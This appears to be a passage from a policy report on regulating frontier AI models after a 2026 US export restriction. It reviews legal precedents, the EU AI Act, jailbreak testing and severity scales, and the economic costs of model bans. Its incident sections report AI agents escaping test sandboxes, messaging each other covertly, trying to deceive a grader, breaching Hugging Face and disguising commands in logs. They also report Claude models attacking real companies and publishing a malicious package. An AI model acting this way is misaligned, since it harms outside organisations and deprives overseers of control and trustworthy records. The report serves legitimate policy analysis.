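The companies also argued that the EPA should consider lead from petrol separately from the lead people took in from food and paint. Wright compared this to asking how much harm the fifteenth sleeping pill in an overdose had done. His reasoning only partly weakens the defence that a model adds little to existing risk. Lead from different sources builds up in the body, whereas an attacker who already has a working exploit gains little from a second model that writes the same one.

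In the benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a workplace exposure limit set by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, and OSHA had cut the limit from 10 parts per million to 1, mainly on the assumption that no level of a carcinogen is safe. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, held that OSHA first had to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed at the old limit, and that the agency could eliminate or reduce it.

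Stevens allowed the agency to act without certainty. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a glass of chlorinated water was plainly not significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes might well be. The agency could also make cautious assumptions as long as reputable science supported them. In 1987, after workers had waited seven years, OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again, this time with estimates of the risk that justified it.

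The two rulings differ partly because the statutes behind them are worded differently. Under the benzene standard, Anthropic's retest would be a strong defence, because officials would struggle to show that taking Fable 5 offline reduced the danger if eight other models could write the same exploit. Under *Ethyl*, officials could reply that Amazon's finding was suggestive and the possible harm severe.

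Health regulators also have faster powers for emergencies. OSHA can issue a temporary standard that takes effect immediately, but only if workers face "grave danger" and the standard is necessary to protect them. It must publish its reasons and, within six months, replace the standard with a permanent one. Employers can challenge the temporary standard directly in a federal appeals court. OSHA issued one for benzene in 1977, but a court blocked it before it took effect.

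### The Pfizer ruling

European courts have dealt with the same problem through the precautionary principle. In December 1998 the European Union's member governments banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. The governments feared that bacteria would become resistant to it and pass the resistance on to bacteria that infect people, making related human medicines useless. The EU's scientific committee thought the evidence did not justify a ban. Pfizer, the manufacturer, challenged the ban in court.

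In 2002, the EU's General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, upheld a ban on the antibiotic virginiamycin in animal feed (*Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, case T-13/99). It ruled that authorities may act before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent, but not on a "purely hypothetical" risk based on scientifically unverified conjecture. The available data must adequately support the concern, even if they are not conclusive.

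Authorities must also begin with a scientific assessment by independent experts. They may reject the experts' advice, as the governments did here, but they have to give reasons of at least equal scientific weight. Any restriction must be proportionate. Authorities have to choose the least burdensome measure that would work, and its drawbacks must not be out of proportion to its aims. The virginiamycin ban set a date by which the Commission, the EU's executive body, had to re-examine it. In its 2000 guidelines, the Commission says precautionary measures should be kept under review as the science develops and should treat comparable cases alike.

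Amazon's report would probably have met the first requirement in the Pfizer ruling, that the danger be more than conjecture, because its researchers had obtained real exploit code. Proportionality would have been harder to show. Anthropic blocked the reported technique with a new classifier, so officials would have had to explain why they could not simply require one, and why other models that produced the same code stayed on sale.

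### The AI Act's steps

The EU's AI Act now deals with such cases directly. It has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, seven weeks after the June order. Those enforcement powers began on schedule, but Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that recent amendments postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later.

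A case can start with the scientific panel, 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed on June 1. The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU. The European Commission's *Article 90* text also requires the panel to describe the facts and give its reasons. A simple majority of members must approve an alert, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

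An alert does not itself restrict a model, but it allows the AI Office to investigate. The office can demand documents under Article 91. It can evaluate the model under Article 92 if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. A systemic risk is a danger of large-scale harm from one of the most capable models. Any request for access to the model under Article 92 must include a purpose, reasons and a deadline. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. Evaluators can get the same access as the developer's own employees, including to the weights, and can make the developer switch off any logging that would record what they test.

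Article 93 then lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can request that a model be restricted, withdrawn or recalled whenever this is "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article sets a clearer standard of evidence for adding a safeguard such as a classifier than for taking a model off the market. Courts would probably apply the requirements from *Pfizer* to restriction, withdrawal and recall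 as well, since proportionality applies to everything the Commission does.

The July procedural rules give the Commission a quicker route in emergencies. When there is an urgent risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures and keep a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding, one that looks sound at first sight, that the developer broke the Act. The Commission therefore could not use this route against a dangerous model whose developer had met all its obligations. Articles 90 to 93 do not mention interim measures, so a developer might also challenge the Commission's power to order them.

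Article 94 of the Act gives developers some protection by applying the procedural rights in the EU's product-safety law. Officials must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond. In an emergency they can act first, but they must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. A developer facing a fine gets access to the Commission's file and at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

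The Commission does not appear to have announced any alert, restriction or recall under these articles so far. In an explanation for developers, it calls informal technical dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if those are not enough. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the scientific panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) also considers the office badly understaffed. Nobody yet knows whether the office could complete these steps in days if it had to.

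### The June order by comparison

The table compares the June order with the two emergency procedures described above.

| | June 2026 order | OSHA emergency standard | Restriction under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons given | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, with no details | Published finding of grave danger | Exact grounds, stated to the developer |
| Evidence shared | Only by word of mouth, according to Anthropic | Published with the standard | File access guaranteed only in proceedings over fines |
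| Scope | Both models, for every foreign national | What is necessary to protect workers | What is necessary and appropriate |
| Time limit | None announced | Six months | None fixed, but prompt review if officials acted before a hearing |
| Appeal | Lawsuit on constitutional grounds or for exceeding the statute | Federal appeals court | EU courts |

A regulator working under *Ethyl* or *Pfizer* might have restricted Fable 5, at least briefly, on a report like Amazon's, so the amount of evidence was not necessarily the order's weakest point. But the regulator would have had to give written reasons, which a court could have compared with the report.

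### Secret orders and favouritism

Critics of the order argue that a private letter based on no published standard lets officials favour some companies and punish others. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that the department also negotiated the June 30 settlement privately, leaving the next company without guidance. Rasser objects that the outcome depended on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". Amazon competes with Anthropic in AI, but it has invested so much in Anthropic that it had little reason to want Fable 5 offline.

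Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that Trump's June 2 order setting up a voluntary review never defines the "trusted partners" who get early access to a model. The White House could reward its allies by choosing them as partners.

Many people suspected that the export controls were a continuation of Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by celebrating the next day, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have expelled the company. In Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the military's AI centre, said that even if the jailbreak was a real concern, the order "still smacks of an ongoing vendetta".

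Judge Lin's later finding of retaliation makes that suspicion more reasonable, but it concerned another department and events in February and March. There is also evidence against the suspicion. Shanahan himself thought that Anthropic and the Pentagon had been moving towards a truce, and the Commerce Department lifted its controls within three weeks. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published another explanation, that officials were making a disputed safety decision and used export controls because no other tool was immediately available. That would also explain why a worry about a jailbreak led to a ban on foreigners. The public evidence doesn't settle the question, and a written finding in June would have been the government's best defence.

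Officials have argued mainly that the matter was urgent. One told Politico that they used export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate had failed. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, criticises the lack of a published standard but takes the need for speed seriously, because a government cannot recall a dangerous capability once it has spread. An ordinary rule takes months to make, which is too slow to stop an attacker who could use a jailbreak the same evening.

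Officials have good reasons to keep some information secret. Publishing a working jailbreak would give it to attackers, and releasing intelligence about who is trying to obtain a model could expose the source. But these reasons don't justify keeping the evidence from Anthropic, which had already heard about the jailbreak from Amazon, or from a judge, who can examine classified material in private. They also don't justify hiding the standard officials applied. Hoefer notes that without a standard, nobody can tell whether the government restricts models for adding to the danger or simply for having a sensitive ability. He suspects that agencies will drift towards the second test because it is easier to apply, and it would cover nearly every frontier model.

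The Atlantic Council and Rasser both want Congress to create a proper emergency power. Under the Atlantic Council's proposal, officials would send a written finding to congressional committees within 48 hours, and an order would expire after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. But the finding would have to show "broad, ongoing harm". That standard is stricter than those in *Ethyl*, *Pfizer* and even the benzene ruling, and it would stop the government from acting until people had been hurt.

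Under Rasser's version, a new agency would spend up to 72 hours checking a credible report of an acute threat. It could then impose temporary limits as a precaution while it prepared a written decision within 30 days. He thinks 72 hours is realistic because evaluators would be testing one specific claim about a model they had examined before its release. If the 72 hours had started when Jassy told the government about the jailbreak on June 11, Fable 5 could have stayed online during the check until June 14, two days longer than it did.

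## What tests and jailbreak reports can prove

In the 72 hours that Rasser proposes, evaluators could easily check whether a reported jailbreak works. It is much harder to determine whether the model would help a capable attacker break into a hospital, and no single test can show this.

### What each kind of test measures

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do without safeguards. Developers often switch off their classifiers for these tests to learn the model's full ability before deciding which safeguards it needs. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes this use in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). If a model could enable serious harm without extra safeguards, its developer adds them. A high score is therefore a good reason to add safeguards, but it is poor evidence of how dangerous the model is with those safeguards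 in place.

A red-team exercise measures a model's safeguards. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. This outside evidence supports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5's safeguards are strong. But FAR.AI published it four weeks after Fable 5 returned, so the result probably applies to the version with the new classifier and not to the one Amazon tested.

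A jailbreak report proves that there is at least one way through the safeguards. It doesn't show how many others there are, or how much an attacker could do with them.

With all of these methods, a success proves more than a failure does. A model that completes an attack in a test has that ability, at least under the test's conditions. A model that fails may still have the ability, because the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools. Likewise, red-teamers who find no universal jailbreak have shown only that finding one would take more effort than they spent.

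In the UK AI Security Institute's April 2026 tests, Claude Mythos Preview finished a simulated 32-step attack in 3 of 10 runs, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even a 30% rate would worry a regulator, because attackers can try again, and ten attempts at that rate would produce at least one success 97% of the time. However, a real network may have staff who notice the first attempt and block the next, while practice networks usually have no such defenders.

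An attacker who keeps trying is also more likely to get past a model's safeguards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that tests AI models, reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons. For models released in November 2026, the figure was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 tries on Astra and 12 on Neon. In practice, a developer might suspend the account before then, so the single-attempt figure is most useful for comparing models.

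Models can distort results too, as Bengio and colleagues warn, by recognising a test and behaving better during it, or by cheating.

### Comparison with other models

The best check on an alarming result is to give other models the same task, with the same tools, time and number of attempts. Without this comparison, a regulator cannot judge marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing models already pose. Anthropic used this method when it retested Amazon's findings, and CAISI used it in 2025 to compare DeepSeek's models with leading American ones.

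A comparison covers only the task the testers chose, and testing a single step of an attack can make two very different models look alike. Suppose one model completes each step 90% of the time and another 98%, and that any failure ends the attack. The difference is hard to notice on one step, but over 32 steps the first model succeeds about 3% of the time and the second about 52%. Anthropic's retest covered only single steps, so it is weak evidence about whole attacks.

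Comparisons can also hide differences in speed and scale if testers record only whether a model succeeded. Two models might find the same flaw, one in ten minutes by itself and the other after two days of prompting by an expert. An attacker with the faster model could work through thousands of targets. Testers can measure these differences by recording the time, cost and human help each success required.

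### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks starts with a comparison to existing tools. Anthropic outlined the scale on June 30, 2026, when it announced Fable 5's return, and published a fuller draft a few days later. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes it as modelled on CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners are helping to draft the scale.

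The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores. If the jailbreak gives an attacker no new capability, the assessor stops and rates it CJS-0.

In an invented minor case, a researcher tells a model that she is a student and gets it to point out flaws in an old shopping website. A free scanner finds the same flaws just as easily. In an invented severe case, somebody uses a public forum to share a prompt that makes a model carry out almost any part of an intrusion as well as an expert would.

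| Axis | What it measures | Minor case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the attacker gets beyond existing tools | 0, because a free scanner does the same | 4, because the output is expert-level |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Not scored | Top score: almost any kind |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Not scored | Top score: works on the first try |
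| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Not scored | Top score: already public |
| Level | | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The student's prompt stays at CJS-0 no matter how widely it is known. The severe case resembles one of Anthropic's examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks. Mitchell (2026) reports this example as CJS-4 in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

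An assessor can raise the total score but not lower it. Reasons for raising it include that nobody can block the jailbreak soon, or that it exposes a single critical flaw in very widely used software. The second reason matters because a technique that works on only one flaw scores zero for breadth, however much damage that flaw could do.

A rating can also go out of date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before then would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw. A CVSS base score does not change in this way. A regulator relying on a CJS rating would need to know its date and which tools the assessor compared.

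The discoverability axis is a poor fit for the worry the government stated in June. A jailbreak that takes specialists months to find scores zero on that axis, but a foreign intelligence service can afford to employ specialists for months. An assessor could raise the final level to account for this, though the draft does not list it as a reason for doing so.

The scale also favours the argument Anthropic had just made against the June order. If Anthropic's retest was right, Amazon's finding gave attackers no new capability and would rate CJS-0. Marginal risk is a sensible thing to measure, but because measuring it can favour the developer's case, there is reason to let someone else assign the score. Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, writes from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, decide for themselves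 when to update safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system in November for grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match the first three in Anthropic's earlier draft.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

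In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. It was the most serious AI security incident of the summer, and it did not involve a jailbreak. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its public products and relied on sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

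The agents could install software through a shared service called Artifactory. They found ways to leave messages for one another on it and exploited its flaws to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

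Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because nobody could exploit the flaw they were supposed to use. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden text without breaking into anything. But they believed that the automated grader would also check how they had obtained it, although OpenAI had never implemented such a check. So they tried to deceive the grader, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

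Between July 10 and 13, the agents used Hugging Face passwords and access tokens left exposed online, and previously unknown flaws in the company's systems. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did a smaller part. Some agents refused to take part. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own side until July 19.

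The test scores would have been a poor guide to what these agents could do. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198, which anyone reading the score would have taken to be beyond the models' ability. The test was also meant to measure agents working alone, but METR found that they achieved things together that they could not have achieved separately. Cheating could instead have inflated the scores, because the grader would have accepted the shortcut answers.

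OpenAI's June test, in which Sol failed to complete a browser exploit by itself, also did not indicate what a large group of agents would do.

Records of what the agents did were not fully reliable either. METR found that agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. A regulator who asks for a developer's logs after an incident may need a way to check them against other records.

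### The signs OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several warnings before July, but they came from what its agents did during training and testing, and not from benchmark scores:

- On May 8, an agent in training tried to trick Artifactory into giving it internet access, and failed.
- By May 26, agents had succeeded. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access.
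- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On July 5, after Artifactory had crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. They repaired the service, and the company resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how important the message board was. OpenAI now says that some of these signs should have prompted an earlier response. That admission is credible because it embarrasses the company, but nobody outside the company has checked the full sequence of events. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to 13. METR says the period started on June 26, but it reviewed almost nothing from before July 7 and did not cover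 the events of May.

METR had also warned more generally that rogue deployments, in which agents operate without their developer's permission, would probably become substantially more robust in the coming months. Daily AI Bites' *METR Study* quotes this forecast. METR had based it on a pilot study and could not have told OpenAI which system would fail.

Better monitoring might have prevented the attack. OpenAI has tools that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the tools' current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate after it knew what to look for, so the tools might have done worse in July.

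### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April.

In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The models used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords, and none had to break out of a sandbox.

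The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the company was real in all four runs but never stopped for that reason. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it realised that the system was unrelated to the exercise.

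Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers use, after noting that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used. Mythos 5 behaved worse because it mistook the real world for a test, whereas researchers usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test.

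Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. That fairly describes how the models got online, but it fits Opus 4.7's behaviour less well, because Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company.

Anthropic had no reported warning comparable to OpenAI's alarm of June 27. The evidence was in transcripts that nobody had reviewed carefully enough. Occasional spot checks would probably not have helped, since a random sample of 1,000 runs would have missed all six about 96% of the time. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

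These breaches also complicate the usual objection that laboratory targets are easier than real ones. In two of the three incidents, Claude had trouble reaching its fictional target and got into a real company instead. Some real systems are badly protected, so a model that fails a hard test can still be dangerous to them.

### Containment failures and misuse

In both companies' incidents, the developer failed to contain a model during testing, and no outsider had asked the model to attack anyone. Misuse, by contrast, requires a person who wants to do harm and can get access to a model. The two dangers need different remedies, because a better classifier on a public product won't help contain a model that its developer is testing with classifiers switched off. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's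 normal instructions and software. Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked what Claude did.

The breaches therefore do not show that the June order was right. The Commerce Department feared that foreign military intelligence would get hold of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and limiting who could use them would not have fixed a sandbox at OpenAI or a misconfigured machine at Irregular. The breaches do support the broader warning that models can attack real organisations. Until then, the evidence for that warning came largely from exercises and from flaws found by defenders.

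They also show that testing carries risks. Testers often have to remove safeguards to measure a model's full ability, so asking for more tests is a less mild step for a regulator than it seems. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the US government finished designing its voluntary hacking tests only days after the two companies disclosed their breaches. Those tests measure how well a model hacks, not whether its developer can contain it.

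OpenAI has since become quicker to respond. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI also says it can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. In November, California sued the company, alleging at least 80 escapes from test environments. If that number is right, escapes were common, and the Hugging Face attack was an unusually harmful one.

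### How often attackers use known flaws

Evidence about misuse has to come from what attackers do. According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded software flaws, so a model that finds 1,000 flaws has not made 1,000 attacks likely. This average may understate the danger of the worst flaws, though, since attackers choose the ones that are useful to them.

A steady share of flaws used by attackers is also less reassuring when the total number of recorded flaws doubles. At 1.4%, attackers would have used around 670 of the flaws recorded in 2025 and about 1,400 of those recorded by mid-November 2026.

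VulnCheck's figure does not show how many attackers used AI, or which model they used. It also leaves out undetected attacks, and flaws that attackers use before anyone records them. The flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited at Hugging Face were unrecorded at the time, so they would not have appeared in the count on July 11.

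## What restrictions cost innovation and security

Even a regulator who knew exactly how dangerous a model was would need to know what people would lose without it. Users lose access while the model is offline, and they may permanently lose some harmless uses if the developer adds a safeguard to bring it back. Companies that have seen one model suddenly withdrawn may also hesitate to depend on the next. Researchers have mostly measured the effects of short interruptions, usually by studying programmers, whose work often leaves a dated public record.

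### Italy's month without ChatGPT

In March 2023, OpenAI discovered a flaw that had let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Italy's data protection authority then said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. It ordered the company to temporarily stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy on March 31. OpenAI restored access on April 28, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*).

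Italy's ban on ChatGPT came without warning and was unrelated to how Italian companies were performing. Researchers could therefore treat it as a natural experiment, an event outside their control that affects one group but not a similar one, and compare Italians with people in nearby countries who still had ChatGPT.

Kreitmeir and Raschky, two economists at Monash University in Australia, studied Italy's ChatGPT ban using records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the ban. A year later they replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which has a larger sample and a very different result.

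| | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | More than 8,000 | More than 36,000 |
| Compared with | Austria and France | Austria, France and Spain |
| Main measure | Software releases | Several kinds of coding activity |
| Main result | Releases fell by half for two working days, among programmers who listed an employer or institution | No significant overall change in output |

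The 50% drop is small in absolute terms. On a typical day, only 2.4% of programmers with a listed employer or institution published a release, which is a finished version of a program that other people can download. The ban cut that share by 1.2 percentage points. These programmers' total activity on GitHub did not change significantly, and programmers without a listed employer or institution showed no effect.

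In the later version, Kreitmeir and Raschky did find that Italians resolved fewer of the bugs and requests listed for their projects. But less experienced programmers, who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days. Project owners also accepted a larger share of these programmers' proposed changes. One possible explanation is that the ChatGPT of 2023 often wrote faulty code, and beginners wasted time on mistakes they could not spot. The economists concede that ChatGPT may also simply have distracted them.

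Many Italians got around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped within days. Use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, also jumped. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available. A ban that people could not evade might have had larger effects.

The 2024 study covers only the first four working days of the four-week ban, because Easter followed. Programmers had also been able to use ChatGPT for only four months, so few can have reorganised their work around it. The study therefore cannot show the effects of a ban long enough for companies to miss deadlines, hire more people or move work abroad. Current models are also far better at programming than the ChatGPT of 2023, so a similar ban now might not help beginners.

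### What investors thought the ban would cost

Share prices reflect what investors expect in the future, so they can show costs that a few days of coding records would miss. Bertomeu and colleagues rated listed Italian firms by how many of their workers' tasks ChatGPT could do or help with. They then compared these firms with firms of similar size, profitability and industry elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, shares in the most exposed Italian firms did about 9% worse than shares in less exposed ones, and smaller and newer firms suffered more. A simpler comparison between whole industries in Italy gave a gap of about 5.5%.

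A 9% fall is far too large to reflect only one month's lost work. If a company's shares are worth 15 years of its profits, a month without profit would lower their value by only about 0.6%. Investors must have expected a longer-lasting problem, or the exposed firms had other trouble at the same time. To test the second explanation, Bertomeu and colleagues looked at August 2022, when the credit-rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy's government debt, and did not find the same pattern.

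The exposed firms' shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban had damaged investors' confidence in how Europe would regulate AI. If so, most of the 9% came from uncertainty about future rules and very little from the month offline. Other explanations of the share prices are possible, but this one fits the arithmetic.

The 9% also does not measure a loss to Italy as a whole. The total value of the Italian stock market did not change significantly, perhaps because large listed companies gained when their small private rivals lost a cheap tool.

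The journal version of the study, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), focuses on financial analysts. During the ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who followed the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate. The gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares also widened, which makes trading more expensive.

### Programmers without Fable 5

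The June 2026 order allowed a similar experiment with a much stronger model. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 programmers who used Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension and compared them with 8,908 who used Claude Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, normally labels a programmer's work with the model that helped, so Hua could see who had switched. During the suspension, about three-quarters of the Fable 5 group's work was labeled Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of solving real software problems.

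Hua measured how often projects accepted proposed code changes within a week. The rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the suspension. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to 4.3 points, so Fable 5 may have made no difference. Programmers also did not slow down during the suspension, when they proposed 5.0 changes a day, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out and 5.2 after it returned.

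This measure could hardly have detected a large loss. Before Fable 5's release, projects were already accepting about 93% of these programmers' changes. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the programmers had approved 95% themselves, and the typical change was accepted in under half an hour. People who approve their own work will probably keep doing so with a slightly weaker model, even if the work is worse or takes longer. Three days was also too short for anyone to become dependent on Fable 5.

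Losing every AI coding tool would probably slow programmers more than losing only the best one. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers engineers at Microsoft who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in January 2026. They completed more changes than colleagues who used neither tool, and the gain lasted until the study ended in late April. Microsoft owns GitHub, so it had an interest in the result, but the contrast with Hua's finding is plausible because programmers who lost Fable 5 could switch to a good substitute the same day.

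Users lose little from a short restriction when they have good substitutes, but the restriction is also less useful because attackers can switch to those substitutes too. Restricting a model with no close rival would protect people more, but they would also lose more. Hua's result is therefore a poor guide to how much people would lose if a model far ahead of all others were withdrawn.

### Lasting rules

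Laws written for frontier models are too new for anyone to have measured their long-term effects, so the closest evidence comes from older laws on other subjects.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits what companies can do with personal data. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47%. Using a model of the app market, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third. This estimate doesn't include the value of better privacy.

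Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the missing apps. Google announced a minimum technical standard in December 2017 and later removed apps that did not meet it. Apple's store, where the privacy law applied equally, had no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues had considered changes in Google's policies but thought they came too early or too late to explain the disappearances. The Oxford researchers say Janßen's team overlooked these removals.

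The law probably caused some of the fall, but nobody can say how much without Google's own removal records. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The survey left out developers who had gone out of business, so it may understate the effect.

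Janßen and colleagues also found that the number of new apps that became popular fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Developers could not tell beforehand which apps would succeed, so they abandoned some that would have. This lends some support to Wildavsky's case for trial and error, though Google's clear-out makes the size of the effect uncertain.

The evidence from France is cleaner, because many French labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. These firms must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found unusually few innovative firms just below that threshold. When demand for their exports grew, firms just below it also increased their innovation less than other firms did, apparently because they did not want to grow past 50 employees.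 The paper estimates that the rules reduce total innovation in France by about 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

Patents for small improvements fell, but radical innovation did not, because a firm that is going to cross the limit anyway has reason to aim for an invention valuable enough to justify the extra duties. The rules also led inventors to focus more on labour-saving machines.

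Other research finds that rules can increase innovation. Aghion and colleagues cite work finding that innovation rose in US states that made it harder to dismiss employees. Workers may put more effort into new ideas when their employer can't easily take the rewards by threatening to fire them. By contrast, research on multinational companies found that job protection reduced radical innovation but did not affect small improvements, the opposite of the French result. The effect appears to depend on the rule and on how researchers measure it.

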